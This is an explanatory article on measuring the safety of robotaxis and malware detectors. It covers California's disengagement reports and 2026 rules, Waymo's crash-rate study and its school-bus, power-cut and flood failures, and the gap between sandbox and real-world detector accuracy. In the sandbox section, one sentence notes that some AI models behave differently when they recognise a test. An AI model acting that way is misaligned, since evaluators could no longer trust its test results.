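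Disengagements caused by technical faults may have little to do with crashes, or safety drivers may have prevented the crashes those faults would have caused. In the second case, the faults would matter a great deal once the driver was gone. The study cannot separate these explanations because it starts from crashes that happened and relies on the companies' own descriptions.

A better test would compare each company's disengagement rate with its later crash rate without safety drivers. For years, the public data didn't allow this because companies stopped reporting mileage to the DMV once they deployed their cars. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that Waymo volunteered its driverless mileage but other companies did not. Researchers can't calculate a correlation across companies from one company's crash rate.

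### The case for publishing the counts

Despite these faults, Claims Journal called the reports the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public. The DMV never endorsed the ranking, and its spokesman said in 2020 that the reports weren't meant for comparing companies or reaching "broad conclusions on technological capabilities", because permit holders test in different ways and places.

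The counts were more useful for raising questions. Nuro's average fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025, while it drove a quarter fewer miles. A regulator who sees such a drop can ask whether it reflects worse software, harder roads or more cautious drivers. The definition had faults, but the DMV did not have to abandon it. Pete Kelly, an automotive analyst quoted by Claims Journal, wanted policymakers to specify more clearly when a driver should take control and to require fuller descriptions.

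### The rules of April 2026

On 28 April 2026, the DMV adopted rules that replaced disengagement reports with several narrower measures because, it said, the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Its *Final Statement of Reasons* also records that stakeholders had pushed for one of the replacements, a count of system failures, to avoid burdensome reporting of routine takeovers.

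The new requirements depend on the type of permit and on how much the car relies on a person. A Level 3 car drives itself but needs someone ready to take over, which Level 4 and 5 cars don't need. The table combines the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* with its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

| Measure | What counts | Testing permits | Deployment permits |
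|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | A person takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably | Tests with a driver, monthly | Level 3, quarterly |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in an active traffic lane, cannot continue, and someone must retrieve or drive it | Driverless tests, monthly | Levels 4 and 5, quarterly |
| Hard braking | The system brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least 0.5 seconds and cuts speed by at least 3 m/s, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Both kinds, monthly | Only in the application, for the previous 12 months |
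| Miles | Distance each car drives in autonomous mode | Both kinds, monthly | All, quarterly |

The braking threshold is roughly half the acceleration of gravity, and 3 m/s is about 7 mph. Reporting under testing permits starts 120 days after the rules take effect, or late August 2026 if they took effect on adoption. Companies must also send the DMV their federal crash reports, whichever permit they hold, and any notices police issue for traffic violations by their cars.

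The rules improve on the old system. Mileage reports from deployed fleets will let outsiders calculate crash rates without relying on companies to volunteer the data. Immobilisation reports must include how long the car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks. The DMV had previously learned of such incidents only from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly. A company must also report every system failure that led a test driver to take over, even if its simulations predict that no crash would have followed.

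The rules also set minimum test distances. For an ordinary car, a company needs 50,000 autonomous test miles before it can apply to deploy. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash would show only that the car has fewer than about 6,000 crashes per 100 million miles, more than 30 times the reported human rate. Most of the assurance will have to come from the safety case that the DMV also requires, which is a structured argument with supporting evidence.

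### What the new measures can miss

The system-failure count still depends on a company's judgement, and it leaves out precautionary takeovers. Some of those are needless, but others happen because the driver sees trouble coming before the car has visibly failed. It is also unclear whether prediction and planning errors count as "malfunctions", since a car can make them with every component working as designed. In the reports that Khan and colleagues analysed, the most common known causes of disengagement were wrong predictions, such as misjudging where another road user would go (24%), and poor planning (21%). The DMV's definition includes "degraded" performance, which may cover such errors, but a company that reads it narrowly could leave many of them out.

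Hard braking is difficult to interpret. It can be a fault, and federal regulators investigated Cruise over inappropriate hard braking after several rear-end collisions. It can also be the right response, such as when a child runs into the road. A car that fails to notice the child and doesn't brake produces no braking report. If a safety driver brakes instead, that doesn't count either, because the automated system didn't do the braking. The 35 mph threshold also excludes slower city streets, where cars meet many pedestrians and cyclists.

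The immobilisation count may omit cars that block traffic and then recover. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in the road when traffic signals went dark, but the California State Assembly says they completed their trips. A car that resumed driving by itself would not meet the definition of an immobilisation, however long it had been stopped. The rules are less clear about a car that resumes on a remote assistant's advice. The definition requires someone to retrieve or drive the car, but the reporting form lists a remote assistant's command as a way to move it.

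Differences in where companies drive also still make their records hard to compare. Companies must give coordinates for each failure, immobilisation and braking event under a testing permit, but they report miles only as a total for each car. An analyst can therefore see that most of a company's failures happened downtown, but not whether most of its driving did. Reporting miles by road type would let analysts compare companies on similar roads.

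## What robotaxi fleets showed once the safety driver was gone

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, so no safety driver hides their mistakes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared their crash rate with that of human drivers. Over 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than people did, counting crashes of the kind that people report to the police.

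### Which crashes to count

Companies must report crashes of automated cars to the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Until June 2025, they had to report any physical contact, however slight. Human drivers report far less. Teoh and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of American crashes in 2019 were never reported to the police. Comparing all of Waymo's reports with police records would therefore make its cars look worse than they are.

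The researchers began with 1,692 federal records from all companies and merged duplicates to get 977 incidents. They dropped about a quarter, mostly because the incident happened off public roads, a human was driving or there was no real crash. They then read the company's account of each of the remaining 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors and the fact that it belonged to a well-known company. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the cases where they didn't. They counted every "maybe" as a yes, which works against Waymo.

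Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 372 of the 736 incidents. The researchers judged 25 of these reportable, 39 possibly reportable and 308 not reportable. Counting only the 25 would put Waymo's crash rate 88% below the human rate, while counting all 372 would put it 83% above. The result therefore depends heavily on subjective coding, but Waymo's advantage would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly dismissed about 139 of the 308 minor incidents.

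The human baseline was the number of crashes in police records from California, Arizona and Texas, divided by federal estimates of the miles driven in the same urban areas and years. It excluded freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate.

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
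| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

Waymo drove a larger share of its miles in San Francisco than human drivers did, but reweighting the human rates to Waymo's mix of cities only changes the overall gap from 68% to 67%. Differences within each city are harder to correct for. The San Francisco baseline, for example, includes Oakland, which was outside Waymo's service area. The Austin figure is based on two crashes, so it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles.

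If the human average is the highest tolerable crash rate, Waymo had a margin of 2.78 crashes per million miles. There is no sign that this margin disappeared when the safety driver was removed. A 2017 study by two of the same researchers estimated that the crash rate of Google's test cars, which had safety drivers, was 64% below the human rate. The two studies counted crashes differently, so the similarity between their results is only rough evidence.

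The margin for the worst crashes is much less certain. Waymo's driverless cars had no fatal crashes in the period, but human drivers would have been expected to have only about 1.1 over the same distance. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of having none. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than the human rate, partly because about half of its cars in reportable crashes were empty.

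The results cover only Waymo, because no other company published its mileage. Teoh and colleagues also caution that a crash rate below the human average doesn't make a car "safe", since that average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers.

Their data end in December 2024. Over the next two years, Waymo's cars failed in several ways that mostly didn't involve collisions, so even an up-to-date crash rate would barely have reflected them.

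### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, some Waymo cars began to slow or stop for buses and then drive on too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to a software release dated 20 August, which changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The software already had a feature to keep cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. After the change, the software could wrongly calculate that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking it, and the car would move off to clear the way.

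Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case, on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a media report about a car that passed a bus in Atlanta on 22 September, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Waymo's engineers traced the fault that month while investigating a rise in such incidents. The company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, before filing a recall in December. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

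The Austin school district counted 19 violations, five of them after Waymo sent it a letter on 5 November reassuring it about the updates. Some cars didn't receive the fix until 17 November, so those five don't prove that it failed. An incident on 12 January 2026 is stronger evidence that the problem remained. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, describes how an empty Waymo car stopped for an Austin school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

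This time the car had stopped correctly, and then a person's mistake set it moving again. The update may have removed the original cause, but the same violation could still happen for another reason. Five other vehicles also passed that bus, which makes it easier to believe Waymo's claim, reported in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), that the updated cars did better than human drivers around school buses.

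On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 cars. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said every car had the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo responds that it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). The November update didn't end the violations, though later changes may have.

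### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant for confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the requests for confirmation came faster than the assistants could answer them, and cars stood waiting in the road.

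During a December power outage in San Francisco, just over 800 Waymo cars entered the affected area and had 1,593 stoppages, The Voice of San Francisco reports. Each stoppage lasted at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo had about 70 remote assistants.

Such a system can fail abruptly. Suppose, for example, that 70 assistants are on duty and each request takes one of them a minute. They can answer 70 requests a minute, so at 60 a minute most cars get a quick reply. At 80 a minute, the queue grows by ten cars every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes more than four minutes to reach an assistant. A test at 60 requests a minute would not reveal this delay.

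SFCTA, the county's transport authority, says people had to retrieve Waymo cars in at least 63 instances, so the California State Assembly's statement that the cars completed their trips can't be true of all of them. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. A city employee who rang Waymo's hotline for emergency services spent 53 minutes on hold.

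Anyone in the street could see the failure, but its scale took longer to emerge. At a state hearing in January, Waymo refused to disclose the number of stoppages, calling it a trade secret, and a judge reprimanded the company.

Waymo introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its service, and it says they worked in smaller outages. It can now notify the whole fleet of an outage so that cars cross junctions with failed traffic lights without requesting confirmation. This should prevent the backlog, but only another large outage will show whether it does. The change also removes a check on each car's decisions.

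In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that a car that pauses in a traffic lane to wait for advice, in a way a human driver wouldn't, may be better labeled Level 3 than Level 4. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

### Flooded roads

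On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected the water, slowed down and drove in, and the flood swept it into Salado Creek. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 cars and software dating back to March 2022. Whereas the school-bus fault came from an update that reduced an existing margin, the margin on flooded roads with higher speed limits had apparently never existed, and nobody had discovered this.

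Waymo responded the same day by restricting where and when its cars could drive if flooding was likely, using weather information and changes to its maps. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall in May. The restrictions failed within weeks, when another empty car drove onto a flooded road and got stuck during a storm in Atlanta on 20 May. Waymo told AJC (2026), an Atlanta newspaper, that the flooding began before the weather service had issued a flash-flood advisory. Waymo didn't answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to a burst water main.

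The temporary fix could only keep cars away from floods that Waymo expected, leaving the original fault in place for all others. Waymo then suspended service in five cities, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

### What Cruise's car did after a crash

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian, throwing the person into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit the pedestrian and stopped, then moved again and dragged the person 20 feet.

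Even a careful driver might not have avoided the first impact, but most would have checked where the person was before moving. Crash statistics count the whole event as one collision, caused mainly by another driver. A simulation that ends at the moment of impact leaves out the second, avoidable injury. To test for this failure, engineers would have to keep the scenario running after the impact and include a person under or beside the car.

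The California State Assembly says the DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to drive without a human operator, and its owner, General Motors, later closed the robotaxi service. According to Teoh and colleagues, this crash and Uber's fatal crash in 2018 were each enough to shut down a self-driving programme.

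### Why a good average can hide a bad scenario

An average crash rate gives rare situations very little weight. In 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 47 reportable crashes in 40 million miles. Suppose they had also hit a child in each of the 19 school-bus violations that Austin's school district later counted. The fleet would clearly have been unsafe around school buses, but its crash rate would have risen only from 1.18 to 1.65 per million miles, still 59% below that year's rate for human drivers.

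Rare situations also come up more often as a fleet grows. Suppose a hazard occurs once every 5 million miles. Waymo drove about 0.5 million driverless miles in 2022 and 40 million in 2024, so the expected number of encounters would have risen from 0.1 to 8 a year. A company that tested for 50,000 miles, California's new minimum, would have about a 1% chance of meeting the hazard. The public would see a fault that testing had not revealed, even if the failure rate per mile stayed the same.

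As a robotaxi fleet expands, its cars encounter new situations as well as driving more miles. Waymo's driverless cars used no freeways during the period that Teoh and colleagues studied. *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the company later offered freeway rides in four metropolitan areas, then suspended them all in May 2026 while it worked on how its cars handled construction zones. In June, Waymo issued a recall because several cars had driven past ramp-closure signs into construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

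The cars in a fleet also share software, so they can all fail in the same way at the same time. In a fleet of 1,000 cars, each car might stall once in 1,000 days on average. If the stalls are independent, about one car stalls per day, and the chance of more than ten stalling on the same day is about one in 100 million. If a shared fault causes the stalls, the average can be the same, but all 1,000 cars stall together about once in 1,000 days, which can block traffic across a city.

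Shared faults also weaken the evidence from a clean record. If neither fleet stalls for 100 days, each has 100,000 clean car-days. For the first fleet, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 stalls per 100,000 car-days. For the second, the same record is only 100 independent trials, so the bound is about 3 fleet-wide stalls per 100 days, however many cars are in the test.

Real fleets fall somewhere between these extremes. The school-bus fault was in all 3,067 recalled cars, but it showed only when one of them met a bus in certain circumstances. During the power cut, the cars were closer to the second fleet, because hundreds of them met dark signals and relied on the same assistants. But shared software also let Waymo correct the school-bus fault across its fleet in 12 days, which nobody could do with human drivers.

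### Waymo's record and the regulators' answer

Waymo has often answered criticism of particular failures by citing its overall safety record. When it announced the school-bus recall, it said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). At San Francisco's hearing on the power cut, its representative cited 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse. Both times, the company also accepted that it had to improve.

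The reply is a good argument against banning the cars. If they injure far fewer people per mile, replacing them with human drivers because of a few school-bus violations would probably cause more injuries. But it doesn't settle whether the cars should drive past schools at pick-up time before a fix has been shown to work. Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop operating at those times. In an email sent on NHTSA's behalf on 24 November 2025, Topka asked whether Waymo had done so or planned to (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). The agency's later recall query likewise concerns one remedy rather than the company's average injury rate.

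California has moved towards narrower controls too. When Cruise's cars were blocking emergency crews in August 2023, the DMV could only suspend or revoke the company's permit, so it negotiated with Cruise, which agreed to halve its fleet. Under the rules of April 2026, the DMV can order a smaller fleet, ban driving in certain areas, weather or hours, or require a person in the car. A company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has corrected the problem. Reports of immobilised cars must also state whether several from the same company were stuck at once. The new powers suit a fleet that performs well on average but has a known weakness, because the DMV can restrict driving in the dangerous situation and leave the rest of the service running.

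They still depend on someone discovering the weakness first. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that after the failed response to a power cut, regulators should go further and demand some proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. A test of that would need to include hundreds of cars, the remote assistants and the emergency hotline, because one Waymo car at one dark junction would probably have passed.

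## Malware detectors tested in sandboxes and run on real computers

People who write malware (malicious software) keep changing it to get past detectors, whereas most road users don't try to fool a robotaxi. Some malware even behaves differently when it is being tested. Researchers can still measure fairly well how much a detector's performance differs between tests and the field, because they can check its results years later, when dozens of antivirus companies have examined the same files.

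Antivirus products usually apply a chain of filters. They first check a file against blocklists and signatures, which are patterns taken from known malware, and then use static analysis, which examines the file without running it. These filters settle most cases. If they can't decide, the user can run the program, and a **behavioural detector** judges it by what it does. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024; IEEE conference proceedings, 2025) tested this last filter on 2018 records from real computers.

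### How a behavioural detector works

When a program runs, monitoring software keeps a record, called a **trace**, of actions such as creating files, starting other programs or changing the Windows registry, where Windows keeps its settings. The simplest of the three detectors that Kaya and colleagues tested counts how often each pair of neighbouring items, such as a folder and the file inside it, appears in a trace. A neural network, trained on traces labelled malicious or harmless, turns the counts into a score. If the score reaches a threshold, the detector labels the program as malware.

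The **true-positive rate** is the share of malicious programs that the detector flags. The **false-positive rate** is the share of harmless programs that it flags. Raising the threshold for flagging a program lowers both. Researchers often compare detectors' true-positive rates with each threshold set to give a false-positive rate of 1%. At that setting, a detector that guessed at random would catch 1% of malware.

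Developers usually collect the training traces in a sandbox in the security engineer's narrow sense, an isolated computer where they can run malware safely. But a customer who opens an attachment won't wait for it to run in a sandbox first, so the detector has to classify a trace recorded on the customer's own computer.

### From 95% to 17%

Kaya and colleagues obtained about a million traces that an antivirus company had recorded on customers' computers in over 100 countries between January and July 2018. The traces came from about 25,000 harmless programs and 900 malicious ones, all of which the company's earlier filters had failed to classify. For comparison, the researchers gathered traces of about 150,000 programs from two commercial sandboxes. They trained the detectors on programs first seen before April 2018 and tested them on later ones.

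| Training traces | Test traces | Malware caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | about 95% |
| Sandbox | Sandbox, with malware families in field proportions | 63% |
| Sandbox | Real computers | 17% |
| Sandbox, with the researchers' fixes | Real computers | 22% |
| Real computers | Real computers | 49% |
| Real computers, with the researchers' fixes | Real computers | 52% |

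A detector that missed about 5% of malware in the sandbox thus missed 83% on real computers. Even the 17% it caught is higher than a developer could expect, because the researchers trained many versions of each detector and averaged the 20 that did best on the field test. A developer with traces from only one sandbox would have had to choose by sandbox score, and the versions that averaged 95% in the first sandbox caught only 11% in the field.

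The researchers first kept the sandbox traces but changed how often each malware family appeared, to match the malware that had got past the company's earlier filters. This lowered the score of the versions they used from 93% to 63%. Replacing the sandbox traces with field traces lowered it by another 46 percentage points. Poor fidelity doesn't account for all of this second drop, because the harmless programs in the field were also harder to classify, and the researchers had adjusted only the mix of malware.

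Antivirus products miss much less than 83% of malware, because their earlier filters catch most of it. In an example from Kaya and colleagues, those filters catch 95% and the behavioural detector catches 80% of the rest, for a total of 99%. If the detector caught only 17% of the rest, the total would still be nearly 96%, but the product would miss about four times as much malware.

### The hard cases left over

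Researchers usually take their test malware from public collections, which include many old, well-known families. In the field test set, 24% of the malicious programs belonged to no known family, compared with 5% in the sandbox set. Even in the sandbox, the detector caught only 38% of malware from no known family.

The harmless programs were also harder to classify in the field test. Almost 8% of them were updates to Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus software, while the sandbox test set contained only two such updates. These updates make sensitive changes to a computer, as malware does, and the field-trained detector gave them about two and a half times the average score for harmless programs.

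Many researchers also discard files on which antivirus engines disagree, because the correct label is uncertain. The engines disagreed on about 28% of the programs in the field test, compared with 16% in the sandbox test. When Kaya and colleagues discarded these programs, the field-trained detector's score rose from 49% to 67%. Discarding them makes the labels more reliable, but a detector on a real computer has to classify them too.

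Microsoft saw a similar drop with Project Ire, an AI agent that analyses suspicious files. According to Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, it caught 83% of the malware in public sets of Windows drivers. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that it caught 26% of the malware in about 4,000 files that automated systems had failed to classify. The drivers and these files probably differ in other ways too, so the way the files were selected may not explain the whole drop.

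### Why sandbox traces mislead

Related programs behave more alike in sandboxes than on real computers. Kaya and colleagues measured how much the traces of such programs differed, on a scale from about 0 (identical) to about 1 (nothing in common). For programs from Opera, a browser maker, the average difference was 0.05 and 0.07 in the two sandboxes and 0.69 on real computers. Part of the reason is that real people click on things. On customers' computers, the launcher for the game platform Roblox sometimes updated the game and sometimes started it, but it never started a game in either sandbox.

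Each sandbox also affects the traces in its own way. In one sandbox, run by a Chinese company, 9% of the programs touched a Chinese web browser called Sogou Explorer, and all of them were malware. The company had probably installed the browser to make the sandbox resemble a typical Chinese computer. On real computers, only 0.2% of programs touched it, and none of those was malware. The browser had therefore given the detector a clue that worked only in the test. Kaya and colleagues found over 100 such clues.

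Some malware stops early or hides what it does when it detects a sandbox, much as some AI models behave differently when they recognise a test. This evasion raised one detector's sandbox score, because evasive malware leaves very short traces and the detector learned to treat short traces as suspicious. In the sandbox, the detector caught 90% of malware from nine families that probably evade sandboxes and 83% from 21 other families. On real computers, it caught 20% from the evasive families and 23% from the others. The difference between the groups on real computers could be chance, since the test included only 49 programs from the evasive families. But very short traces there were no more likely than others to come from malware, so they didn't help the detector identify it.

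The researchers also tried a filter that rejects traces unlike those in the training data. When they tuned it to reject 10% of sandbox traces, it rejected 53% of the field malware and 39% of the harmless field programs. An antivirus company could use such a filter to flag when a detector is likely to be unreliable, but the detector still did poorly on the traces the filter accepted.

### Training on traces from real computers

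Training detectors on traces from real computers raised the true-positive rate from 17% to 49%. The remaining gap comes partly from cases that are hard to classify and partly from malware that behaves differently from one computer to the next.

Kaya and colleagues then tried several fixes. For the sandbox-trained detector, they matched the mix of malware families in the training data to the mix found on real computers, which raised its score to 20%. They also trained it to represent two traces of the same program similarly, so that it would rely less on features specific to one sandbox, which brought its score to 22%.

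For the field-trained detector, the researchers replaced yes-or-no labels with degrees of suspicion. A program that five antivirus engines had flagged counted as about 0.35 malicious, and one that 20 or more had flagged counted as fully malicious. This change and the training on pairs of traces together raised the score from 49.5% to 51.8%. The test set had only about 400 malicious programs, so the gain is about nine more detections. The researchers also chose the best settings on the same test set, which tends to inflate small gains.

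Kaya and colleagues list scores for six versions of the detector on their project website:

| Version | First sandbox | Second sandbox | Real computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox-trained, chosen by score in first sandbox | 95.0% | 60.7% | 11.2% |
| Sandbox-trained, chosen by score in second sandbox | 94.0% | 70.4% | 13.9% |
| Sandbox-trained, chosen by field score | 93.2% | 63.5% | 16.7% |
| Sandbox-trained, with fixes | 69.0% | 57.6% | 21.6% |
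| Field-trained | 9.0% | 20.9% | 49.5% |
| Field-trained, with fixes | 10.0% | 19.6% | 51.8% |

The better a version did in the first sandbox, the worse it generally did on real computers. Robot simulators often ranked policies correctly even when they misjudged success rates, but a developer who relied on this sandbox would have rejected the two best detectors. Part of the reversal comes from how the researchers chose the versions, some for their sandbox scores and others for their field scores. But that can't explain why field-trained detectors did so badly in the sandboxes, where many of the clues that work on real computers evidently don't appear.

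More field data would help, but the researchers doubt that it alone would close the gap with the sandbox score. In a related experiment, the detector caught 35% of malware after training on a quarter of the field data, 41% after half and 46% after all of it. If every doubling kept adding 5 or 6 points, ten times as much data would add less than 20 points.

### When malware is rare

A false-positive rate of 1% sounds low. Suppose a detector with a true-positive rate of 95% checks a million programs, of which 1,000 are malicious. It correctly flags 950 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless programs, or 9,990. Only about 9% of its alarms are real. This share is the detector's **precision**. If *p* is the share of programs that are malicious, then

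precision = *p* × true-positive rate / [*p* × true-positive rate + (1 − *p*) × false-positive rate]

The table shows how precision changes with *p* when the false-positive rate stays at 1%. The last column uses the true-positive rate that Kaya and colleagues found in the field.

| Malicious programs | Real alarms per million programs | False alarms per million programs | Precision | Precision if the detector catches only 17% |
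|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% | 94% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% | 65% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% | 2% |

Security staff will soon ignore alarms if 91% of them are false. When one program in 1,000 is malicious, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1% for half the alarms to be real. Overlooking this effect of malware's rarity is called the **base-rate fallacy**. The effect comes only from case mix, so using the field's share of malware in the formula corrects for it.

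A detector's precision also depends on what share of the files it scans are malicious. On the 4,000 leftover files, Project Ire had a precision of 89%, a false-positive rate of 4% and a true-positive rate of 26%, which together imply that just over half of the files were malicious. If only one in 1,000 had been, then at the same true-positive and false-positive rates, fewer than 1% of the files it flagged would have been malicious.

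False alarms are a problem for large language models too. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) asked Google's Gemini 3 to judge from sandbox reports whether 1,000 programs were malicious. It caught 96% of the malware but flagged 8.8% of the harmless programs. If one program in 1,000 were malicious, those rates would produce about 91 false alarms for each correct one.

The researchers then had Gemini write detection rules and kept about 8,600 that flagged none of 7,006 harmless programs. By the rule of three, each rule could still have a false-positive rate of up to about 0.04%, and errors that small can add up over thousands of rules. Together, the rules flagged 1.6% of harmless programs in later months. A majority vote among the rules, Gemini and a static classifier cut this to 0.03% while still catching 96% of malware. If one program in 1,000 were malicious, about three-quarters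 of the vote's alarms would be real.

That is a large improvement, but Saul and colleagues tested it only on sandbox reports for files from 2019 and 2020. It may lose accuracy on real computers, as earlier detectors did. Gemini 3 is also much newer than the files, so it may have learned about some of the malware during training.

### Training on the future

A common way to test a detector is to shuffle all the files and hold some back at random. Malware comes in families of similar files, so the detector trains on close relatives of the test files, including some that appeared after them. On a real computer, it has to recognise families that didn't exist when its makers trained it.

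Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured the effect with 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, a tenth of them malicious. They used the **F1 score**, which combines precision and the true-positive rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × true-positive rate / (precision + true-positive rate)

Drebin, a well-known detector, scored 0.91 on shuffled apps but 0.58 when trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years. Another detector, MaMaDroid, fell from 0.83 to 0.32.

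An unrealistically high share of malware can hide this loss. When 90% of the apps in both training and testing were malicious, MaMaDroid scored 0.97 on shuffled files and 0.96 on files in time order. But a program that labeled every app malicious would have scored 0.95 on that test.

Kaya and colleagues kept their files in time order, so their gap has a different cause. It also appears as soon as the detector is deployed, whereas the loss from new malware builds up over time. Detectors are usually retrained to handle new malware, but an extended version of the Android study, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently.

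Putting the files in chronological order does not guarantee a fair test either. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) ran five detectors on two Android datasets that cover the same years and follow the rules Pendlebury and colleagues proposed. All five did consistently better on one of the datasets. Its makers had counted an app as malware only if at least 15 antivirus engines flagged it, compared with four for the other dataset. The higher threshold may have selected malware that is easier to recognise.

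### Two checks from 2026

In *The Illusion of Success*, Tegegn and Rubin (2026) tested six Android malware detectors on apps from 2011 to 2023, repeatedly training them on two years of apps and testing them on the next two. Papers that introduce such detectors typically report F1 scores of around 95%. In these tests, the average F1 score on the main dataset ranged from 65% to 94%, depending on the period. On average, the detectors caught 80% of malware in the first test year and 67% in the second. They still recognised at least 90% of harmless apps in both years, so most of the loss was missed malware.

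Those tests used equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps. When one app in ten was malicious, F1 scores fell by about 20% on average. Tegegn and Rubin put the share of malicious apps on Google Play at under 1%.

They also built a deliberately naive detector that uses only package names, the labels programmers give to groups of code, which don't show what the code does. Its F1 score was only about 5% below that of Drebin, the best of the six overall, and in one period it beat all six. A high F1 score on such data is therefore weak evidence that a detector recognises malicious code. *Simplicity Performs, But Should It?* (Bettaieb, D’hooge and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that malware benchmarks often overvalue complex models, and recommends comparing such models with very simple ones.

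The other check concerns Windows files. Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection*, trained static detectors on two public datasets and tested them on files from the same source and on four other collections. These are the results for the detector that did best on its own data:

| Test files | Malware caught at 1% false positives | Malware caught at 0.1% false positives |
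|---|---|---|
| Held back from the training datasets | 97.5% | 91.3% |
| TRITIUM: threats found in real use in 2022 | 96.3% | 81.1% |
| INFERNO: malware made with attack-simulation tools | 86.5% | 81.9% |
| SOREL-20M: a large collection, mostly from 2017 to 2019 | 35.5% | 14.8% |
| ERMDS: files altered to disguise their code | 9.4% | 3.0% |

The detector's performance dropped only slightly on TRITIUM, at least at 1% false positives, even though those files were newer than its training data. It collapsed on SOREL-20M, whose files come from roughly the same years as the training data, so age alone can't explain the losses. Even with the disguised files added to its training data, the same type of detector caught only 6% of the malware in SOREL-20M.

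None of these figures is a field rate, because nobody knows how closely each collection matches the files that reach customers' computers. But a vendor that tested only on held-back files or TRITIUM would have had no warning of the worst results.

### What antivirus companies can measure

Academic researchers can't easily repeat the work of Kaya and colleagues with newer malware. To collect field traces, they would need monitoring software on many people's computers and permission to use the data. They can't rerun old malware instead, because the servers it depends on have often shut down. Kaya and colleagues know of no other published study with a dataset like theirs, and the dataset's terms of use prevent them from sharing it.

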